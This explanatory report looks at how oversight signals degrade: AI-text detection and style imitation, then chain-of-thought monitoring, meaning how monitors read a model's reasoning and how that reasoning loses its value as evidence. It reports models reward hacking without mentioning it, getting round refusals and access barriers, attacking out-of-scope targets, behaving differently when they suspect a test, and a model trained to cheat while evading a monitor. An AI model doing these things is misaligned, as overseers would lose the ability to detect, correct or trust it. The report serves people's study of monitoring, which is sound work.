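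AI-assisted letters may still show some trace of effort. Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of pressing the button to generate them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. The extra editing may not have caused the increase, since people may spend longer on jobs that suit them. An institution could record editing time on internal reports, but staff who knew about it could leave a draft open without working on it.

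### Telling a person from a machine

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more often than the real person when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. According to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) in *Who are you?*, judges in that study chose GPT-4.5 with the persona in 73% of games.

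Judges therefore picked the real person in only 27% of those games. Being picked as human had a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 (27% divided by 73%), and a ratio below 1 means that it was evidence of being the program. Judges weren't simply guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, only 23% of the time. Without the persona instruction, the newer models did not pass reliably, so a careless attacker might still give a program away, but an overseer can't count on that.

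Readers can do much better with finished articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four readers who seldom or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also 52% of the human ones, so a flag from one of them had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

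Five other readers, who often used AI for writing or editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones in the same batch. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once, when it labeled an AI article as human. The vote stayed accurate when the researchers had the AI text paraphrased, and when they used o1-pro, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, with instructions to make the text seem human. Nobody had trained these readers or told them which answers were right. Russell and colleagues found the first reader by chance and recruited four more with similar experience, so the skill doesn't seem to be a fluke.

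A single practised reader is less reliable than the panel. One caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Readers relied partly on words and sentence patterns that AI models overused at the time, and all the models tested were from 2024. They may need regular exposure to new models to stay accurate.

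General familiarity with chatbots may not be enough to recognize AI-written text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses conversations from a Turing test with 284 people. In that test, neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models was consistently linked to accuracy. Russell and colleagues' best readers regularly worked on AI-written prose, and they judged articles, which offer more structure to examine than a few minutes of chat.

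Detection software also did well on the articles, though results varied widely by product. The commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero, also commercial, caught every paraphrased article but only 47% of the disguised o1-pro ones. Binoculars, a free detector, caught all of GPT-4o's ordinary articles, 60% of them after paraphrasing, and 7% of the disguised o1-pro articles.

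### False accusations

These error rates matter to honest writers. The table applies Russell and colleagues' results to a hypothetical university that receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. The figures for readers with little experience come from the first batch only, and the others are averages over all five batches.

| Who judges the essays | AI essays flagged, out of 100 | Human essays flagged, out of 900 | Share of accusations that are false |
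|---|---|---|---|
| One reader with little experience of AI writing | 57 | 465 | 89% |
| One practised reader | 87 | 50 | 37% |
| Majority of five practised readers | 99 | 0 | 0% |
| Pangram | 98 | 18 | 16% |
| GPTZero | 85 | 6 | 7% |

The panel made no false accusations, but it judged only 150 human articles, so its true rate could be as high as about 2%, or 18 of the 900 human essays. The rates for Pangram and GPTZero are also uncertain, because Pangram's is based on three mistakes and GPTZero's on one. Every article in the test was either fully human or AI-generated, whereas students and employees often combine their own writing with AI text.

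Some writers will be falsely accused of using AI more often than others. Inexperienced readers took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. Incident reports and audit findings are supposed to have a neutral tone, so a manager who relies on these signs may suspect the most professional writers.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, is a harder problem for detectors than paraphrasing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with trained creative writers at imitating 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of their passages. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each of 30 authors' complete works, Pangram flagged 3% of its passages and GPTZero flagged none.

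Pangram passed every human passage in both tests and only 3% of ordinary AI passages. A pass was therefore strong evidence that a person, rather than an ordinary AI model, wrote the text, with a likelihood ratio of about 33. For the fine-tuned model the ratio was 1.03, so a pass was almost no evidence of human writing. Fine-tuning and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. Detector makers may have adapted since, but an institution can't assume so without testing the detector it uses on fine-tuned text.

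### Telling one person from another

Many approvals depend more on which person wrote the message than on whether a person wrote it. The fraud at Fideuram began with a message whose tone and references seemed right to the chairman.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human imitations of an author's style to those from models given only instructions and examples. After the models were fine-tuned, these readers had about a 74% chance of choosing the AI version as closer to the author's style, and general readers about 80%. But they were comparing it with another writer's imitation, not with the author's own work. The result shows that AI can imitate a style better than a skilled person can, but it doesn't show that AI could fool the author's editor.

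Ordinary people leave less text for models to learn from. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether models could learn the styles of more than 400 everyday authors from a few samples, and found that they still struggled. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models imitated news articles and emails better than forum posts and blogs. A finance director's memo is probably closer to the news articles and emails.

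People who know the supposed writer may be better than strangers at telling that person's writing from AI imitations. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges compared one person's real replies with AI versions. Five strangers chose some of the AI versions at least as often as the real replies, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. This evidence is at best suggestive because the study had few judges and imitated only one person.

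Wellyanto and colleagues made the test harder by having judges chat live. They first ran it without AI. A judge spent up to ten minutes in a text chat with two friends, one of whom was pretending to be the other. Judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily happen by guessing. Those who chose wrong still reported 72% confidence on average.

The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model now several generations old, to build an AI imitation of the paper's lead author, using an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. Judges who knew him chose the real author over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the AI over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10. Guessing could have produced both results, so it is unclear whether the AI imitated him better than his friends did.

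The rounds without AI may be more useful to an overseer, because they suggest that a familiar style in a short chat was already weak evidence of identity when the only possible impostor was a mutual friend. AI removes the need to find such a friend. But the rules forbade questions unrelated to the topic, such as what one friend had given another for a birthday. An officer could ask such questions, although an impostor with access to someone's messages might know the answers.

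Software that compares writing styles may do better than people, but the evidence conflicts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites one study in which GPT-4o's imitations failed to fool established programs of this kind, and another in which more deliberate attacks with freely available models succeeded up to 78% of the time. As with voices, a check that stops casual imitation may fail against a prepared attacker.

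### Understanding

Even if an institution could identify every author, it wouldn't know whether they understood what they had submitted. This used to be a minor problem in fields such as mathematics, because it was hard to write a correct proof without understanding it. AI systems can now write correct proofs for people who don't understand them.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers want to avoid talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions about their results. They also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC received 1,665, according to its public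 list.

The new rules allow AI but require other evidence of understanding. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantial use of AI, submit no more than five papers each, and make those papers public under their own names. For every paper, at least one author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows authors to prepare the talk with AI, but a human author must give it on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

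A video of an author explaining a proof is harder to fake than a paper because an expert viewer may notice when the speaker stresses the wrong step or rushes the hard part. Making the video also takes less time for an author who understands the proof than for one who must first learn it. But live questioning would be a stronger test, because an author can record a video several times and read from a script that AI helped to write, and nobody can interrupt with a question. When a paper has several authors, the video shows only what the speaker understands.

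Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Watching all 1,665 once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable for a conference, but a company that produces hundreds of internal reports a week would have to be selective. STOC describes its rules as experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet that the videos identify authors who don't understand their work.

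FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has also stopped requiring human-written text. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the 2026 rules banned AI-generated text and allowed only disclosed AI help with matters such as grammar. The 2027 rules allow AI-generated text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. Readers can learn from the disclosure how an author produced the text, but not how careful the author was. Accepting responsibility gives authors a reason to check their work, provided someone holds them to it.

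Universities face a similar choice over coursework. An AI detector tests who wrote an essay, while a grade is supposed to certify what the student has learned. Even a correct accusation doesn't show what the student learned, because a student may understand an essay that AI helped to write, or understand little of one written without help. A university that wants to certify understanding could follow STOC in allowing disclosed AI use and asking students to explain what they submitted.

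### Reports, reviews and justifications

The job-site results are most relevant to documents whose main purpose is to show that someone paid attention. An officer who approves an agent's action may have to write a justification, partly so that a manager can see that the officer examined the action. If the approval software offers to draft the justification, the text may become longer and more specific while the officer examines the action less. Freelancers sent most of their AI-written letters within a minute, even though they stood to gain from improving them, and an officer with a long queue has even less reason to edit. As with job letters, this can happen without dishonesty, and a detector of AI-written text would not show which officers had checked the facts.

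A manager can test whether officers' written justifications still help distinguish sound proposals from faulty ones by adding known faults to some proposals and comparing what officers write about each kind. Suppose officers write a detailed approval for 90% of sound proposals and 80% of faulty ones. A detailed approval is then only about 1.1 times as likely for a sound proposal as for a faulty one (its likelihood ratio), so it is weak evidence of soundness, however thoughtful it seems. The test should include only proposals that the company can stop before they take effect.

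Managers who stop trusting written detail may rely on reputation instead, as employers on Freelancer.com did. Cui and colleagues warn that this could favour established workers over newcomers. In oversight, a careful warning from a new employee might get less attention than a careless reassurance from a senior one. Employees who expect readers to discount their reports also have less reason to write them carefully, which would make the reports even less informative.

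AI-generated writing is less of a problem when a document's claims can be checked. STOC's reviewers still judge the paper itself, because a proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it. If an incident report identifies the log entry that shows the failure and the change that fixed it, an officer can look up the entry and test the fix. The officer has nothing to check if the report says only that the team conducted a thorough review.

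## Reading a model's reasoning

The officer who approves payments can look up an invoice, but not why an AI agent proposed paying it. The closest thing to a record of the agent's reasons is its written chain of thought (CoT). Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to read this text and flag signs of trouble. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's view that its CoT monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

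Such a monitor can work only as well as the text it reads allows. Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it can see, such as the CoT. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen substantially in its newest model.

### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that the design of current models forces some of their reasoning into text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads that token in at the bottom of the stack. Any calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows must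 therefore pass through the written text.

Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do without writing. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, where a model has to write out its reasoning to do the task. A monitor can benefit from either. A change in training could remove the propensity at any time, but the necessity should last until models can do the same task without writing.

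Training methods help too. Developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't grade its CoT, so the CoT can contain things that would be penalized in the answer, such as a plan to cheat. Models that exploited flaws in a test often first wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their CoT.

Confidence in CoT monitoring is fairly recent. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) reports that when the company's safety team prioritized monitoring experiments a couple of years earlier, the prevailing opinion was that the CoT was unfaithful, meaning it didn't reflect the model's actual reasoning.

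Even when a task is so hard that a model must reason in writing, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the CoT. The model may be able to take the harmful step without writing about it, as with the changed account number described earlier. A clean CoT is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than an incriminating one is of bad behaviour.

### The warning of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called CoT monitoring a "fragile opportunity". They expected that it could fail in several ways:

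- **Drift.** Further training that rewards only correct answers gives models no reason to keep their reasoning readable, so the text could move away from ordinary language.
- **Direct grading.** Developers might reward the CoT itself for being short or inoffensive, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks right.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same network writes the CoT and the answer, so training the answer to please people could also change the CoT.
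- **New designs.** A different architecture could let a model do long reasoning internally, without text.
- **Awareness.** A model that recognises monitoring might write less or obscure its reasoning.

The list is a good example of forecasting a signal's reliability from what it depends on, although it gave no dates or probabilities. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and weigh them when deciding whether to release it. They didn't propose a minimum score, because nobody knew how much monitorability was enough.

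### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI uses a suite of tests that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. A monitor answers a question about what a model did, and the testers compare its verdict with the known answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with that model, describes three types of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
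- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as one that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something that a separate check can establish, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The monitor may see only the CoT, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score, g-mean², is in its simplest form the share of misbehaviour it flags multiplied by the share of good behaviour it leaves unflagged. In intervention tests, the score also corrects for answers that would have been the same without the intervention.

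A monitor can't score well by flagging everything or nothing, because g-mean² multiplies the two shares. But the product hides a difference that matters to an overseer, as these invented monitors show.

| Monitor | Misbehaviour flagged | Good behaviour unflagged | g-mean² | How strongly a flag indicates misbehaviour | How strongly no flag indicates good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
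| Cautious | 50% | 99% | 0.50 | 50 | 2 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 4.5 | 8 |

The last two columns are likelihood ratios. The cautious monitor is better for an investigator who must justify shutting an agent down, and the sensitive one for an officer who approves whatever the monitor doesn't flag.

Readability needs a separate test. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate CoTs from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They used only CoTs that led to correct answers on hard problems, because the model must have done the reasoning somewhere to get those right. The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95%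 for coverage.

These ratings are easy to collect and useful for spotting gradual drift. They don't show how a model would behave when trying to evade a monitor, and even a readable, complete argument may not be the one that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Researchers instead look for indirect signs, checking whether the CoT mentions a hint that changed the answer, whether altering the CoT alters the answer, and whether rewording it makes the model perform worse, which would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.

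Controllability is how well a model can shape its own CoT when instructed to. OpenAI measures it with a suite of over 13,000 tasks from a March 2026 paper by Yueh-Han and colleagues. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise it either. A high score shows only that a model can control its CoT, and Davies and Bearman note that the model may never use that ability to mislead anyone.

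### From reassurance to decline

The December and March papers both gave overseers reasons for confidence. Guan and colleagues found that longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors did substantially better with the CoT than with actions alone. Yueh-Han and colleagues' main finding is the title of their paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The table compares it with two earlier OpenAI models. The first row comes from OpenAI and the other two from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results OpenAI published in the same document.

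| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT instructions followed, for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT instructions followed in AISI's test | Not reported | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without a CoT | Not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length because long ones are harder for models to control. AISI also found much less control over longer reasoning, so its 93% figure doesn't mean that Astra can control an hour's worth of text.

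The last row measures more directly how much a model needs a CoT. It expresses a problem's difficulty as a length of time. Without a CoT, Astra could manage problems more than eight times as long as Sol could. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do far more without a CoT than earlier models could.

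The reassuring results from December depended on models writing at length. Astra reached good answers with less text, whereas an overseer might have hoped that better models would reason longer and become easier to monitor.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control. It is fairly confident that it didn't grade the CoT directly to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't responsible. It found that controllability rose with the ability to work without a CoT. Unlike in earlier models, controllability also rose during the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that allows more internal reasoning, but OpenAI had not categorically confirmed those reports. If general capability progress caused the change, other developers should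 expect it too, while a cause specific to Astra might be easier to reverse.

### What got worse and what improved

On the Guan suite, monitors that saw only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter CoTs from Astra that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. More of Astra's CoTs were also empty or nearly empty. Among longer CoTs of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments.

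The gap remained in two others, one about destructive actions and one that added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT gave reasons that seemed independent of it. A longer CoT doesn't solve that problem, because the monitor reads a plausible argument that leaves out what changed the answer.

Comparing CoTs of equal length helps identify the cause, but an overseer has to work with whatever the model writes. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. An institution that switched from Sol to Astra at that setting would therefore lose more evidence than the equal-length comparison suggests.

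Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI considers only part of this a real improvement. In two environments, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In others, Astra's misconduct was more obvious, or the monitor had misjudged Sol. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra, so its clearer actions didn't make up for its less informative reasoning.

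Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required it to write out, so the argument from necessity still applied, but to fewer tasks.

Astra also behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model respects restrictions and its users' intentions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
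|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety program's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the CoT. If its monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. These detection rates are hypothetical, but a drop in flags is weak evidence of better behaviour when the CoT has also become less informative. The first three rows are more convincing because they concern what the models did.

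Even those tests may make Astra look better than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test. In the simulated coding tasks, its CoT showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found it in about half of Astra's CoTs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. These counts also leave out any suspicion that Astra didn't write down.

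AISI's tests of behaviour were less favourable. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, its CoT always discussed what was in scope, even when Astra then went out of scope, and a monitor could have used that discussion. Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated, so its behaviour against real targets remains uncertain.

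OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the model, that monitorability had fallen and that auditing models requires more than reading their CoTs. It released Astra mainly because of the alignment test results, but said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the resulting dispute co-wrote the 2025 warning. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. Their paper had asked developers to weigh monitorability against other considerations, which allowed OpenAI to report a decline and release the model anyway.

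### Disclosures from Google and Anthropic

Google's latest results are less alarming. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as Davies and Bearman quote it, describes monitoring as "more challenging compared to past models" but calls the chain of thought (CoT) legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Google also found that, for CoTs of equal length, Argon's controllability was no higher than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

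How reassuring that comparison is depends on the earlier model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its CoT than any model available in October 2026. Cheng says nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't yet exist. If Cheng is right, Astra's score is a sharp change for OpenAI's models but not an industry record. A forecaster who started from OpenAI's low scores would have overestimated how far other companies' models were from this ability.

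Cheng also quotes evidence about direct grading, one of the dangers that Korbak and colleagues had named, from Google's report. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training process put direct pressure on the CoT. The share of reward hacks (cases where the model gained reward by cheating) that the CoT did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

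If honest solutions never mentioned hacking, a CoT without such a mention would have had a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favour of honesty at the start (100% divided by 11.2%) and less than 3 at the end. The model cheated more over this period, but an overseer who counted incriminating phrases would have seen an apparent improvement.

Anthropic has also raised concerns, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. Davies and Bearman report that Claude Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more control over its CoT than the earlier Mythos Preview, using the prompt that brought out the most control. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Models' reasoning may therefore be becoming more faithful even as they gain more control over it. Both can happen because faithfulness describes what a model usually does, while controllability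 describes what it can do.

All three companies reported some worsening, but their figures don't support a ranking. The companies used different tasks, prompts and definitions, and each ran most of its own tests.

### Five conditions for a useful chain of thought

Davies and Bearman propose a common set of disclosures. They treat CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions, where an early failure undermines everything after it. For each condition, they chose from 21 candidates something developers could report. They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026.

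| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should report | Disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CoT exists, and complex reasoning needs it | The model reasons internally | Access for qualified outsiders to raw CoTs and relevant design details | Partial |
| People can read it | The text drifts into compressed or unusual language | A legibility score | Partial |
| It reflects the actual reasoning | The model justifies an answer it had already reached, or the text carries hidden content | Results from several faithfulness tests | Partial |
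| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, or accepts a bad excuse | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses | Partial |
| It adds something to watching actions | The CoT tells the monitor too little, or action monitoring catches up | The gain from reading the CoT | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, since no company has fully disclosed any of the first four items. All three companies report the gain from reading the CoT, but even those results come from tests too different to compare.

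The framework helps locate Astra's problem. Astra's CoTs were mostly readable, although AISI found that they were more compressed and had more unclear phrases. The first condition weakened most, because Astra could do more without writing out its reasoning. The last condition also weakened. Compared with Sol, monitors did better when they saw only Astra's actions and worse when they saw everything, so reading the CoT added less.

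The other results depend on outside access to a model's reasoning. Apollo couldn't compare how aware Astra and Sol were of being tested because it had no access to Sol's CoT. AISI found that the reasoning summaries that ordinary users see were missing for up to 80% of the reasoning in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. An institution that plans to monitor an agent through these summaries should first check how often it receives them.

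### A possible cause

OpenAI says it didn't significantly grade the CoT, but that leaves another explanation open. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested what happens when developers don't grade the CoT but accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because a program that grades complex work can seldom check everything its designers care about.

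Yan and Hewitt trained three openly available models on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards:

- The instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The model had to score two responses that people liked equally, but earned more by favouring the one from Google's Gemini.
- The model had to write working code, but earned a reward only for code that passed some tests and failed others.

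By the end, the models trained with faulty rewards showed the wrong behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for copies trained with correct rewards. A CoT monitor flagged only 18% of those cases. The models with faulty rewards typically wrote about the task as stated and then did what had earned the reward. On the first task, a model could reason about staying within the word limit and then produce an answer three times too long.

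The monitor passed the CoTs of 82% of bad answers, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2 in favour of a good answer (100% divided by 82%). That is about as informative as a stranger's judgement of a cloned voice. A stronger monitor helped only a little, because the text mostly didn't contain the information. Average monitorability also stayed low when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the instructions, so the failure doesn't require an open contradiction between the task and the reward.

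These experiments used smaller models and extreme rewards, and they don't establish why Astra changed. But they show that a model's reasoning can fail to match its behaviour even when the developer doesn't grade the CoT. A promise not to grade the CoT is therefore a useful safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee monitorability.

Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy. A language model compared high- and low-scoring answers from the first round of training and described what the reward seemed to favour. The researchers then trained the model again, showing it this description half the time. Monitors now caught 85% of the bad behaviour instead of 18%. The models still misbehaved 79% of the time, so the method mainly makes a faulty reward visible to developers, who would then have to fix it. Monitors also raised more false alarms, flagging some correctly trained models because their CoTs now discussed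 what the reward favoured too.

### Training models to be monitorable

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models directly for writing informative CoTs. For each prompt, the model produces several CoTs, each followed by an answer. The method then measures how much more likely an answer is after its own CoT than after the group's CoTs on average:

reward = log(probability of the answer after its own CoT ÷ average probability of that answer after each CoT in the group)

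Suppose an answer has a probability of 40% after its own CoT and 10% after each of three others. The average of the four is 17.5%, and the ratio of 40% to that average is about 2.3, so the model gets a reward. If all four CoTs contain only a statement that the model will now answer, the answer has the same probability after each, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model gets no reward. The full method also adjusts for the length of the answer.

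This reward could encourage a private code, in which an innocent phrase signals a particular answer. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model if its answers after a given CoT differ too much from the original model's. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative CoTs, and leave monitors out of the training so that the model doesn't learn to tailor its CoTs to a particular one.

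The method was tested on models whose chains of thought had been deliberately damaged. One was a coding model that other training had taught to cheat while evading a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects after training on documents that encouraged concealment and described a monitor.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
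| Coding | Cheating answers flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding | Other answers wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | Defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer CoTs don't explain the coding result. A model that the researchers rewarded simply for writing more produced CoTs of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

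An officer who accepts unflagged code would see the share of it that cheats fall from about 86% to 19%. Most of that improvement comes from the model cheating less, since the share would have fallen to about 27% if only the amount of cheating had changed. An unflagged CoT from the repaired model has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so the monitor remains a weak check by itself.

Results were mixed for a third model, which had learned to write shorter CoTs to save compute. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the savings. On competition mathematics, which wasn't used in training, the method recovered 24%. The paper's abstract says the method recovers "most or all" of the loss, which overstates the mathematics result.

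The method is promising because it treats a monitorable CoT as something developers can produce on purpose. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. They also have not extended the method to agents that work through many steps, where an overseer of payments or software would most need it. Rewarding informative text also cannot help much once a model can do the harmful part of a task without any text.

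### Explanations shown to users

Most users of an AI system never see its raw chain of thought, only a final message and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. Developers withhold the full text partly because competitors could train their own models on it and partly because it can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

The final message is a different signal from the chain of thought (CoT) because developers train it to look helpful and harmless. That training should produce a reassuring tone whether or not the work went well. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing users the raw CoT for a related reason. Companies embarrassed by the CoT might train it to look safe, which would make it as polished as the final message.

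An explanation can become more accurate while the reasoning behind it becomes harder to monitor. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work in the final message four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often. Astra's final messages were therefore more reliable in these tests, even though it gave chain-of-thought monitors less information.

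These tests measured whether messages were accurate, not whether people believed them. A fluent or detailed explanation could raise an officer's trust without improving their decisions. Suppose an officer reviews 100 sound proposals and 100 faulty ones, first without explanations and then with a long, well-written one for each.

| | Without explanations | With long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 60 | 90 |
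| Faulty proposals approved | 30 | 60 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 130 | 130 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 2 | 1.5 |

The officer approves far more proposals, including twice as many faulty ones, and may feel better informed, but makes just as many mistakes in total. A company that looked only at approval rates or user satisfaction would count the explanations as a success.

A company can run this comparison with its own staff, taking the same precaution as in the earlier test of written justifications. It should vary the length of the explanations separately from their accuracy and record how confident the officers feel. If longer explanations raise approvals of both sound and faulty proposals, the officers are responding to the length of the explanations.

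## Estimating when a signal will fail

A company that tests its telephone line every few months knows how often fakes pass today. To plan a replacement in time, it also needs to estimate when too many will pass. It can base that estimate on how long similar checks lasted, the trend in its own measurements, the cost of making a fake, and what experts expect. None of these helps much until the company decides what counts as failure.

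### Defining the failure

For events to settle a forecast, it needs to name the signal, the population, the attacker's budget, the rate at which fakes pass and the date. "AI can fake voices" is useless as a forecast because nothing could settle whether it is true. One person could defend it with a clip from 2017, and another could dispute it because a bank's system rejected a cloned voice last week.

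| Element | Example for the officer who approves payments |
|---|---|
| Signal | The finance director's voice on a live call |
| Population | Officers who know the director, using the company's telephone line, with no warning of a test |
| Attacker's budget | $500, two days of work, one minute of public recordings, one call per officer |
| Fake pass rate | At least 10% of cloned calls pass, while officers still accept 98% of genuine ones |
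| Date | In a test completed by 31 December 2027 |

The 10% comes from the payment example at the start, where the officer needed a likelihood ratio of about 10 before releasing money. If 98% of genuine calls pass, the ratio drops below 10 once more than 9.8% of fakes pass. The condition on genuine calls is needed because officers could otherwise pass the test by rejecting everyone.

Changing one element can reverse the answer. For strangers' voices, the forecast is already out of date, because listeners in the tests described earlier accepted most clones as the same person. The question is open only for listeners who know the director well, and researchers have seldom tested such listeners.

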